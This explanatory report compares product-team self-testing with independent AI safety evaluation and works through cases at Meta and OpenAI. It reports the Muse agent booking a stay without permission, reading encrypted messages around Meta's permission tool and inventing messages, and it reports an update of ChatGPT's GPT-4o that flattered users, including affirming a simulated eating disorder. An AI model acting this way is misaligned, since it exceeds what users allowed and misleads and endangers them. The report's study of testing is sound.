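# Self-testing by product teams versus independent safety evaluation

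## Who tests an AI feature, and what testing has to achieve

Companies that add AI features to their products need to find out before release what harm those features can do. In self-testing, the product team that builds and launches a feature also tests it for safety. In independent evaluation, the tester is someone outside that team, who may work elsewhere in the company, for a firm the company hires, or for an organization with no tie to it. Choosing between the two is difficult because the people who know a feature best usually have the most to lose from a bad test result, while those who can speak freely about it often lack inside knowledge of it.

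AI rules usually rely on self-testing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 90 of 136 provisions provide for self-assessment, while 30 provide for assessment by an independent third party (some offer a choice, so the groups overlap). The third-party provisions mostly draw on financial supervision or data protection law. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that the need for outside evaluation depends on how a company uses a model, so screening job applicants may warrant it while drafting emails with the same model may not.

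### Five possible testers for a shopping chatbot

Suppose a retailer adds a chatbot to its shopping app. Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon's chatbot, Rufus, recommends products and puts them in the shopper's cart. Such a chatbot could cause everyday harms. *AI told us to buy these 8 products* (Morgan) reports that when the British consumer group Which? asked a virtual assistant for the "best" products, the answers included an unsafe child car seat and a mobile phone that was no longer supported.

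Five kinds of tester at or around the retailer could have caught the problem with the car seat. The product team wrote the chatbot's instructions and connected it to the catalogue, and the company judges that team mainly on whether the chatbot ships and whether people use it. A central internal team has the same employer but different managers, and tests features from across the company. A contracted outsider, such as a testing laboratory, works for a fee under an agreement about what it may see and publish. An uncontracted outsider needs only the public app. Which? works this way. For its *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, researchers put 40 questions to each of six AI tools and assessed the answers. But an outsider without an agreement can normally start only after the feature is public. A government body may test by invitation or have legal power to demand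 access.

The literature classifies these testers by their contractual ties to the developer. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) defines a first-party audit as one done inside the developing organization, a second-party audit as one done by a contractor, and a third-party audit as one done by an organization with no contractual relationship to the developer. The product team and the central internal team are therefore both first parties, though their positions differ considerably. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats the three categories as a spectrum of independence. Government bodies are hard to place in this scheme. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) classed the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests AI models, as a second party, presumably because it works by arrangement with developers. A regulator that can compel access needs no such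 arrangement. Many authors also use "third-party" for any outsider, including one the developer pays, so readers can infer little from the term alone about who controls the work.

### Missed harms and overridden findings

A chatbot's recommendation of a dangerous car seat can reach shoppers in two ways. It may be a missed harm, where nobody asked the chatbot about car seats, or a tester asked but didn't know the seat was dangerous. Or it may be an overridden finding, where a tester raised the problem but the company launched anyway because a fix would have taken three weeks. The result is the same for the parent who bought the seat, but the remedies are very different. Catching missed harms takes more knowledge and more testers, while preventing overridden findings takes a tester whom the company cannot easily ignore. Making testers more independent may help a lot with overriding but do nothing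 about missed harms, and it can make those worse if testers give up access to gain independence.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction. It says internal evaluation is weak because developers cannot fully anticipate the risks of what they build and because they have the wrong incentives. These causes are harder to separate in practice than in theory. The paper also describes pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their tests or sign off early. A team that narrows a test under this pressure misses harms for the same commercial reasons that lead a company to override a finding.

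### Four steps between a harm and a changed launch

For testing to prevent a harm, four things have to happen in order. The tester looks in the right place, recognizes the harm there, and reports it undiluted; then the report changes the launch, whether by a fix, a delay or a cancellation. Each step matters only if the earlier ones succeeded, so the chance that testing catches a harm is a product:

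P(caught) = P(looks) × P(recognizes, given looking) × P(reports, given recognizing) × P(launch changes, given the report)

The figures below are invented. They track 100 harms through testing by a product team that knows the chatbot well but is under pressure to ship, and by an outside tester who is free to report what they find but does not know where to look for problems.

| Step | Product team: chance | Harms left of 100 | Outside tester: chance | Harms left of 100 |
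|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks in the right place | 0.8 | 80 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Recognizes the harm | 0.5 | 40 | 0.6 | 18 |
| Reports it undiluted | 0.6 | 24 | 0.95 | 17 |
| The report changes the launch | 0.5 | 12 | 0.7 | 12 |

With either tester, about 12 harms in 100 are found, reported in full and not overridden. The product team misses 60, understates 16 in its reports and has 12 overridden. The outside tester misses 82, understates about one and has about five overridden.

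The same reform therefore helps the product team more than the outside tester. If a protected line to the board raised the product team's chances of reporting a harm and having the company act on it to the outsider's 0.95 and 0.7, the team would catch 27 harms instead of 12. It could never catch more than 40 this way, because it recognizes only 40. The outside tester would catch only 18 even if it reported every harm it recognized and the company acted on every report. It lacks the product team's knowledge of where to look. Raising its chance of looking in the right place from 0.3 to 0.8, with everything else unchanged, would bring its total to 32.

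For real testers, improving one step can make another worse. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes outsiders who generate facts by running their own tests from outsiders who analyze evidence supplied by the company. Outsiders who only analyze the company's evidence depend on the company's choice of where to look, even if they can report freely. A reader of Buck's post added that an assessor who relies on a company's goodwill for access risks losing that access by being candid, and Buck agreed that this was concerning. In the table's terms, the arrangement that raises the outsider's 0.3 may also lower the 0.95.

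All four steps sometimes succeed when outsiders do the testing. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests in which the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers then addressed before launch. These examples don't show how many problems the tests missed.

### When a second tester helps

A retailer might use both testers. In the invented example, each catches 12% of harms and misses 88%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same harm in 0.88 × 0.88, or about 77%, of cases, so together they catch about 23%. If they catch exactly the same harms, together they still catch 12%, and the second tester adds cost without catching any more harms.

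Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out the general case for faults in software. Write a(i) for the chance that method A overlooks fault i, and b(i) for the same chance with method B. Averaged over all faults, the chance that both overlook a fault is

average of a(i)·b(i) = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

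The covariance is positive when the faults that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. If method A is used twice, the covariance becomes the variance of a, which is never negative, so the second pass does worse than simple multiplication suggests unless every fault is equally hard to find. A fault that survived the first pass is probably a difficult one, so the second pass is more likely to miss it too. A different method can do better than multiplication suggests if the faults that are hard for the first method tend to be easier for the second.

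Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment on simulated railway signalling programs. Psychologists had trained some students to check code by reading it and others to test what the programs did, then given them two programs with eight planted faults each. On average, the 27 checkers missed 43% of the faults and the 36 testers missed 48%, but the groups differed sharply in which faults they missed. For one fault, 94% of the testers missed it and only 15% of the checkers did. For another, 78% of the checkers missed it and only 19% of the testers did. From these rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two rounds of checking would leave 24.4% of faults unfound, two rounds of testing 30.6%, and one round of each 18.9%. One round of each would therefore find more faults than checking twice, even though testing was the weaker method on its own. The participants were students,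 and the advantage was wide in one program and fairly narrow in the other, but it appeared in both.

AI models now do some of this checking, and they share blind spots too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate logically. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. Under a standard formula, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that figure above 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time on the main dataset, against 71.8% for its best single member. Judging sentence logic is quite different from looking for harms, but *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measured something closer, the overlap between the defects that AI reviewers report. It was 52% when the same model reviewed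 again and 37–46% across different models. Changing the model therefore helps, though perhaps less than teams seeking a second opinion would hope.

Human testers can also share blind spots because they move in the same circles. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading AI companies. The two groups often share networks and ideas about which risks matter, and they warn of an ideological "monoculture". A retailer that hires its own former safety engineers as consultants gets testers who are on a separate payroll but quite possibly have the same blind spots as before. Both sets of tests can also depend on the same person's decision. If one executive reads both reports and has already decided to launch, adding a second good tester doesn't make the launch any safer.

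### Independence, domain knowledge, incentives and scale

Four properties of a testing arrangement account for most of the differences in the table.

Testers are independent to the extent that their pay, career, access and right to publish do not depend on the people whose work they examine. Independence mainly affects what testers report, but it can also affect whether the report changes the launch, since a company finds it harder to ignore a finding that the tester is free to publish. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding standard, under which an independent evaluator chooses and interprets the tests and communicates the findings without undue influence from the developer or the supplier of computing power, and can repeat the tests and sustain the work over time. Taking part in an evaluation is not enough to meet this standard. In a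 2025 international exercise, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running the models itself.

There are two kinds of domain knowledge, and a single tester seldom has both. Knowing how the feature works, such as which catalogue the chatbot searches and what happens when a product has no safety data, mostly helps a tester look in the right place. Knowing the setting, such as what makes a car seat dangerous, mostly helps a tester recognize a harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says internal teams bring deep knowledge of their systems, while outside assessors bring specialized expertise and fresh methods. It also accepts that internal assessors can do open-ended testing if they are independent enough of the teams that run the main assessments, which is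 the argument for having a central internal team.

Incentives are what the tester, and whoever decides on the launch, stand to gain or lose when someone finds, reports or fixes a harm. They overlap with independence but are not the same. A laboratory on a fixed fee may be free to publish and still have no reason to look hard for harms. Incentives can affect every step, including the first. For example, a team under deadline may leave awkward questions out of its test plan.

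Scale is how much testing an arrangement can deliver across features, uses, languages and kinds of harm. It determines coverage, the share of these that anyone tests at all, and so affects whether testers look in the right place. A retailer with hundreds of features already has a product team for each and could hardly hire an outsider for each. But a product team is small compared with the public, which is one reason to want reports from uncontracted outsiders as well. Longpre estimated in 2025 that about a billion people used general-purpose AI systems, in dozens of languages, and the companies' own testers probably do not speak all of them.

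### Why detection rates are hard to measure

The invented figures are hard to replace with real ones because a detection rate is the number of harms found divided by the number that existed, and nobody has a full list of the harms that existed. Ordinary records do not provide one. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) points out that a bug report shows someone filed a defect, but not how many users encountered it. The public evidence on self-testing also leans toward its failures, because outsiders may never hear of a problem that a product team quietly fixes before launch.

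*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes two ways around this. One is to plant flaws and count how many the testers find. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 copies of models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They had the AI model GPT-6 Astra audit every copy three times without telling it about the flaws. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of the reports, and 60% of those failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. A tester like that recognizes planted flaws very well but could still do badly at the last step, because a product manager with a thousand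 warnings may act on none of them. This method also measures only how well testers find the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant.

The other way is to have two teams search separately and compare their lists. This method, called capture-recapture, needs three counts, which *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) sets out: the defects only the first inspector found, those only the second found, and those both found. Say, again with invented numbers, that the product team finds 20 harms, an outsider finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The outsider found half of the product team's harms, so perhaps the outsider finds about half of all harms, which would put the total at 30. The two lists together contain 25 different harms, which would leave five undiscovered. But this estimate assumes that the two testers' misses are unrelated. If the same harms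 are hard for both to find, their lists overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low. For example, if neither team thought to ask about car seats, both would miss the same harms, and their closely matching lists would lead them to conclude that there was little left to find.

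## Meta: product teams judge the risks of their own features

In 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began to let its product teams do most of the judging of whether their own features were safe to launch. Outsiders know more about Meta's safety work than about most companies', because lawsuits, leaks and a privacy settlement with the American government have made many internal documents public. The documents describe how Meta reviews its products and how some products went wrong, but they rarely connect the two.

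### From human approval to a questionnaire

Under the earlier system, a product team could not release a change to Meta's billions of users until a central internal team of human reviewers approved it. The reviewers assessed whether a feature might violate people's privacy, harm minors or help spread misleading or toxic content. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, a May 2025 story that drew on internal documents, reported that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

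In the new process, the product team first describes its project in a questionnaire. In most cases an AI system then returns an "instant decision" that identifies areas of risk and sets requirements for dealing with them. Before launch, the product team verifies that it has met the requirements. Human review is no longer the default. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk or those where the team wants more feedback, but the product team decides whether to ask for a review.

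Meta's experts set the rules for how the company uses the AI system, so staff outside the product team keep some control. But the product team supplies the facts and later vouches for the result. Suppose the team behind the retailer's chatbot wrongly believed that the catalogue flagged unsafe car seats. The team would say so on the form, nothing on the form would lead the AI system to require a fix, and the team would later confirm that everything was in order.

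The change may affect Europeans less. According to an internal announcement that NPR saw, decisions about products and user data in the European Union would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland.

### Launch incentives and the scale of review

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that privacy is "not what they are primarily evaluated on". Meta evaluates product teams on how quickly they launch, among other things. Krieger also said that some past self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Krieger left well before the new process began, so this is evidence about how teams handled similar forms in the past. It is still relevant because the new process relies on a form and the teams still have a reason to launch quickly.

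A former executive told NPR that Meta is creating higher risks if it launches more products faster with less "scrutiny and opposition". A human reviewer can argue with a product manager, ask a question that is not on the form, or refuse to be rushed. Another former employee called the change almost self-defeating, because outsiders who scrutinize Meta's launches regularly find problems that the company should have taken more seriously. That is also a criticism of the old process, which had let those problems through.

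Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that it still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and that it audits the automated decisions on projects that no human assesses. But according to documents NPR reviewed, Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Under the new process, the product team is also often the one that has to notice that a project is novel before a human expert will see it.

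The best argument for the change is the number of reviews. Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* in March 2026 that the company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. Experts used to spend hours gathering information and filling in standard forms before a review could start. Now, he wrote, AI fills in much of the paperwork, compares products with a library of policies and regulations, and scans proposals and code for problems while engineers are still writing. In most cases AI makes a first pass and human experts double-check it. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy employee who now runs a consulting firm, similarly told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality needs more AI in its reviews, with human checks on it.

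Earlier detection could matter a lot. A team that finds a problem while writing code can fix it easily, but a reviewer who finds it a week before launch has to ask for a delay. Scanning the code also gives the AI system information beyond the team's own description, which would help in the car-seat example if the fault were visible in the code.

Protti wrote in the post that the results "are clear" but did not say how many risks the program found, how many it missed or how many launches it changed. Meta's audits of automated decisions could supply some of this information, though a small audit could leave many mistakes undetected. In an example with invented numbers, Meta carries out 30,000 reviews a year and automates 27,000 of them. Its auditors recheck 300 of the automated reviews at random and find no mistakes. A common rule of thumb, dividing three by the number of cases checked, puts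 the upper limit of the error rate at about 1% with 95% confidence, which would be 270 projects a year. If the auditors read only the questionnaire that the AI system read, they will probably also miss whatever the product team left out of it.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, doubts that AI can do this work. Writing for EPIC in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue that AI replicates patterns from its training, while a main purpose of risk assessment is to identify new or unintended risks. They add that an AI reviewer trained on Meta's past decisions would learn to approve whatever Meta used to approve. The second argument is stronger, but it applies only if Meta trains its system that way, and Meta has not disclosed whether it does. The first is too sweeping, since the AI auditor in the stroke-model experiment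 found nearly all the planted flaws. A capable AI reviewer may well spot a risk that is new to the product team, but it has to know enough about the product and its users, and somebody has to act on its findings.

### The red-team results in the New Mexico trial

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta over harm to children on its platforms, and the case went to trial in early 2026. The evidence included results from Meta's own red teaming in June 2025, in which testers tried to make a chatbot break the company's rules. The chatbot failed in 66.8% of the tests on child sexual exploitation, 63.6% of those on sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8% of those on suicide and self-harm.

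The state used the figures as evidence about the chatbots that Meta offered to the public. Meta said that it never launched the product it had tested, because the tests had raised concerns. It also said that red teaming is meant to provoke failures.

Meta is right about what the percentages measure. A red team picks the prompts it thinks most likely to make a chatbot fail, so a failure rate of 66.8% means that about two in three deliberate attempts succeeded. It doesn't measure how often an ordinary teenager's conversation would go wrong. A better red team would get a higher figure from the same chatbot, and a company that wanted a low figure could get one by using easier prompts. But some users will try hard to misuse most public chatbots, and a chatbot that fails more than half the time when they do is not ready for children.

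The dispute over the launch matters more than the exact percentages. If Meta's account is correct, all four steps succeeded without an outsider, from looking in the right place to changing the launch. If the state is correct, Meta overrode a serious finding. On either account, Meta's own staff found the failures, which is evidence against the idea that insiders can't see what is wrong with their products.

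### Warnings about chatbots and minors

LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, a January 2026 news story, describes other internal messages from the case. They concern AI companions, chatbots that Meta built for company and conversation and released in early 2024. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that it was neither advisable nor defensible to market a product that let adults create romantic AI characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, Meta's global safety head, agreed that safety staff should push to block this.

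Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, apparently accepted part of the advice. According to a message from February 2024, he believed Meta should block sexually explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers, and that adults should not have romantic exchanges with underage characters. But he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", according to a summary of a meeting that month. In March, two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. One said staff had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the AI off, and that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

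These messages describe two kinds of failure. On parental controls, the product team appears to have overruled safety staff who had identified a danger and asked for a specific safeguard. On underage characters, the chief executive seems to have agreed with the safety staff, yet the Wall Street Journal found in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots included overtly sexualized underage characters and would engage in sexual roleplay with users of all ages. An executive's instruction helps only if the team carries it out and someone tests whether it has.

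The messages should be read with some caution because the state chose them to support its case. None of the cited messages came from Zuckerberg, so his views appear only as others reported them. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking" and said that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg directing staff to keep explicit AI away from younger users. In January 2026, about two years after the safety staff's warnings, Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions while it prepared a new version.

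In March 2026 the jury found Meta liable under New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act and ordered it to pay $375 million in civil penalties. JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* reports trial evidence that employees and outside child safety experts had repeatedly warned the company about dangers to children. The verdict covered Meta's platforms and its public statements about their safety, and does not settle what went wrong with the chatbots.

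The chatbots came out more than a year before Meta automated its risk reviews, when human evaluators still did almost all of them. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji note that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved internal guidelines that let chatbots "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta later said this passage was an error. So critics of the 2025 process can't assume that the reviewers it replaced would have stopped a harmful product, particularly one the chief executive wanted.

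### Muse before and after its launch

Meta launched Muse, an AI agent for people aged 18 and over, on September 8, 2026 (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). Muse acts on users' behalf through services they connect to it, such as email, calendar and messages. Each user's agent runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to isolate it from other users' agents and from Meta's own systems.

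Shortly before the launch, Meta's engineers discovered flaws in this barrier that were serious enough to be brought to Zuckerberg's attention. Citing internal documents and a source at Meta, Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that at least one flaw could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive internal databases. At least one was related to a Linux weakness that had come to light in July, so the engineers were relying partly on knowledge from outside the company.

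Several security teams then worked nights and weekends on fixes. Executives wrote in an internal post that this work began on August 27 and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends". Muse launched less than two weeks after the work began. Koebler's source felt managers wanted quick fixes that would not delay the launch, and described the result as "half-baked protections". A Meta spokesperson said the company was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private.

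In this case the first three steps worked, since the engineers found the flaws, understood them and got the chief executive's attention. In response, the teams restricted what Muse agents could reach inside Meta's network, but the findings don't appear to have changed the launch date. It is hard to judge from one anonymous source whether the fixes were good enough, and Koebler notes that a security push of this kind is not necessarily unusual before a major launch. Outside researchers have since found several other security problems in Muse. Meta pays outsiders to look for such problems, and offers $300,000 for a working escape from the virtual machine.

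After the launch, Meta employees who used Muse began to report stranger behavior. In *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, a Reuters investigation, Paul (2026) draws on more than two dozen internal posts, many from a group where staff send feedback to the team building the agent. One employee's Muse had been sending him weather and tide information for fishing when it added the balances of two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with it and feared the details were somebody else's. Others received messages about childcare they had not requested and orders they had not placed. In *‘An extreme privacy violation’*, Constantin (2026) adds from the same posts that Muse booked one employee a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission.

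Another employee got a reminder from Muse to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She wrote that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to read push notifications on Android phones, which can include the text of incoming messages.

Reuters asked staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of AI, to help check this account. The testers prompted Muse to read Signal messages on several devices. On an Android phone, it got the text from push notifications, as the employees had described. On an Apple laptop, it combined the screenshot tool with accessibility settings designed for people with disabilities. In both cases, Muse bypassed Meta's tool for connecting it to other apps. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

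The tests confirmed that Muse could access the messages and showed how. They did not reproduce the behavior that had alarmed the employee, because the testers asked Muse to read the messages and she had not. Reuters could not establish whether the bank balances belonged to real people. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team, which develops its AI, told colleagues that built-in prompts push Muse to engage users between sessions and that it seemed to be inventing messages in response, which tended to be about "the most uncomfortable topics", such as money and security.

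Meta called the reports isolated incidents. Its spokesman told Reuters that the company tests extensively in-house, that Muse can use other apps only with permissions people explicitly grant, and that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, which Meta had already dealt with. *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'* (Ma, 2026) includes a fuller reply, in which Meta said that employee testing is meant to generate feedback for building privacy safeguards and that staff use different versions of Muse from the public's. Meta also said that Android users must opt in to notification access and that Mac users must confirm the permissions twice.

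The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because agreeing to notifications during setup is different from understanding that an agent may read encrypted messages through them. At least two of Meta's own employees were surprised, though they know more about such products than most people do. A company should still not be discouraged from letting its employees complain. The reports also show why a product team's tests need ordinary users as well as experts. The employees could tell at once that something was wrong because they were using Muse with their own phones, families and bank accounts. A test account would not have included personal contacts such as a sister on Signal.

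No public evidence links these faults to the new review process. No published document shows how Muse's team answered a risk questionnaire, what the AI system decided, or whether people also reviewed the product. A product this new seems like a natural candidate for human review, and human reviewers might have approved it too.

Zuckerberg has pointed to Muse's protections in arguing against industry-wide safety standards. He says companies already have good reasons to build safe products, because they want customers' trust and want to avoid legal trouble. (Meta has nonetheless signed the White House accord of September 2026, in which AI companies voluntarily commit to hiring outside auditors.) His argument has some force for faults that users will notice and complain about, such as an unwanted booking, but it is weaker for privacy faults that users never discover. Muse's terms of service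 also hold users responsible for what the agent does, which reduces the legal risk that is supposed to keep Meta careful.

### The assessments under the Federal Trade Commission's order

Outsiders have been checking Meta's privacy reviews for more than a decade. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, settled a privacy case against the company, then called Facebook. The resulting order required Facebook to maintain a comprehensive privacy program and to have an independent professional assess it every two years. Meta has had to review its products for privacy ever since, according to employees who spoke to NPR.

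Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC as its contractor for the work, which made PwC a second party. The FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process, but the Daily Herald reported that the agency's leaders and veterans saw potential conflicts of interest in it. William Kovacic, a former commissioner, said that the country had been trying to protect privacy "on the cheap".

PwC also used a standard that Facebook had written. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, explains that Google and Facebook both chose attestations, examinations in which a company's managers make assertions and the assessor gives an opinion on them. She quotes PwC's statement that "Facebook management developed the company-specific criteria". She argues that, at worst, the reasoning becomes circular because the assessor certifies that a privacy program is reasonable based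 on the managers' assertion that it is.

One of the security experts Gray cites uses passwords as an example. An assessor can check whether a company has a policy that requires strong passwords, or can try to create an account with a weak one. Only the second approach tests whether the policy works. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly distinguishes an audit, which measures a company against criteria fixed in advance, from an assessment, which measures it against a standard that the company sets for itself.

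PwC did not rely entirely on management; it also tested whether Facebook's privacy controls operated as the company said. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) described a privacy program with nine assertions and 61 controls, which are specific procedures such as staff training or security checks on newly acquired companies. PwC sometimes found that controls did not operate as described. For example, an early assessment noted weak monitoring of the phone and device makers that had access to Facebook users' data. Facebook then changed the relevant control, and PwC's later tests found no exceptions. Such a result can mean that the company fixed the practice or that it made the control easier to satisfy.

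Facebook's managers had more influence over what PwC examined. In June 2015 the FTC asked for PwC to "verify in detail" how far its latest assessment had covered the companies that Facebook bought during the period. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, its client. It wrote that it had read Facebook's letter on the subject and that the letter was consistent with PwC's understanding. It also said it had left out affiliates that Facebook owned but ran independently, except where they used Facebook's controls. When the FTC raised acquisitions again in 2017, PwC sent a short letter that again confirmed Facebook's description and referred the agency to the tests in PwC's report.

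PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 found that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". By then Facebook knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, had improperly obtained the private data of millions of Facebook users. The public version of the assessment is heavily redacted, and it is unclear whether Facebook told PwC. If it did not, PwC missed the harm because its client did not disclose it and PwC's own tests did not cover it. It would be worse if PwC knew of a major failure and still gave a favorable opinion. Gray's explanation fits the case in which Facebook did not tell PwC. She points out that the FTC's privacy cases usually arise from problems that a company overlooked or did not properly disclose, and an assessor who starts from management's assertions will rarely find those.

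Google's experience under a similar order was much the same. PwC reported in 2012 that Google had a comprehensive privacy program in place. But the FTC took Google to court for breaking the order after The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had bypassed privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* notes that neither company's assessments prompted the agency to act. David Vladeck, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau when it drew up the orders, had expected auditors to make sure that companies kept the promises in their privacy policies. He later told MLex, referring to the orders, that "we probably would write them differently" now. Gray proposes, among other changes, that assessors report directly to the FTC.

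The FTC wrote its next order differently. In 2020, after a $5 billion settlement over Cambridge Analytica and other alleged violations, it required Facebook to rebuild its privacy program. Facebook proposed an assessor, but this time the FTC, the Department of Justice and an independent committee of Facebook's board all had to consider whether to approve the candidate. The assessor chosen was Protiviti, a consulting firm. Swift (2021) reports in *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'* that Protiviti did not rely on management's assertions and based its evaluation on principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government body.

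Protiviti was still a contractor, yet its report was much more critical than PwC's. Protiviti found that Facebook had the foundations of an effective program but that "gaps and weaknesses" remained and would take substantial work to correct. The outside standard and the stricter approval of the assessor may explain some of the difference. But Facebook's program was only six months old, and any assessor would expect to find more problems in a new program than in a years-old one.

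Protiviti's observations about product teams partly support what Meta did later. It found that front-line product teams control risk day to day in nearly all effective privacy programs, but it also told Facebook to develop independent standards and oversight. Facebook described product teams as the first line of defense, the internal legal, policy and privacy staff who oversee them as the second, and the outside assessor as the third. In its reply to the FTC, Facebook (2021) promised to strengthen its central privacy organization so that it "operates as an independent compliance function". Protti, who signed that letter, wrote that Meta was "empowering product teams" when he announced the new review process to staff in March 2025.

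The two statements can be consistent if the central staff still check enough of the product teams' decisions. Meta has not published the figures that would show whether they do. Protiviti's report is little help, because Facebook and the FTC redacted the specific gaps before releasing it.

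## OpenAI: the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its chatbot, ChatGPT, that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI published a short post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29 and a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2. The May post-mortem describes the tests OpenAI ran before the launch, their results, and why the company went ahead.

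Sycophancy in an AI model means telling users what they want to hear, even when it is false or harmful. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it "has potential". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report of a dangerous case, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

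The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### Changes that looked good separately

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. To update it, OpenAI's engineers fine-tuned a model on examples of good answers and then used reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

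The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight w and the main signal has the rest, the total scores are

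honest answer: 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering answer: 0.5 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The flattering answer scores higher once w is above about 0.43. Suppose w starts at 0.2 and two changes each add 0.15. Either change alone raises w to 0.35, and the honest answer still scores higher. Both together raise w to 0.5, and the flattering answer scores 0.70 to the honest answer's 0.65. Engineers who tested each change separately would have found nothing wrong with either.

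OpenAI did not publish the actual weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. But it also tested the combined model before launch, so it had another chance to find the fault.

### What the checks showed

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, using prepared sets of test questions | Math, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
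| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
| Hands-on testing by expert staff | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users liked it |

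None of these checks measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on deliberate misuse, whereas the people the April update put at risk were mostly asking for advice or company. OpenAI also tested for some other kinds of misbehavior, such as hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a release.

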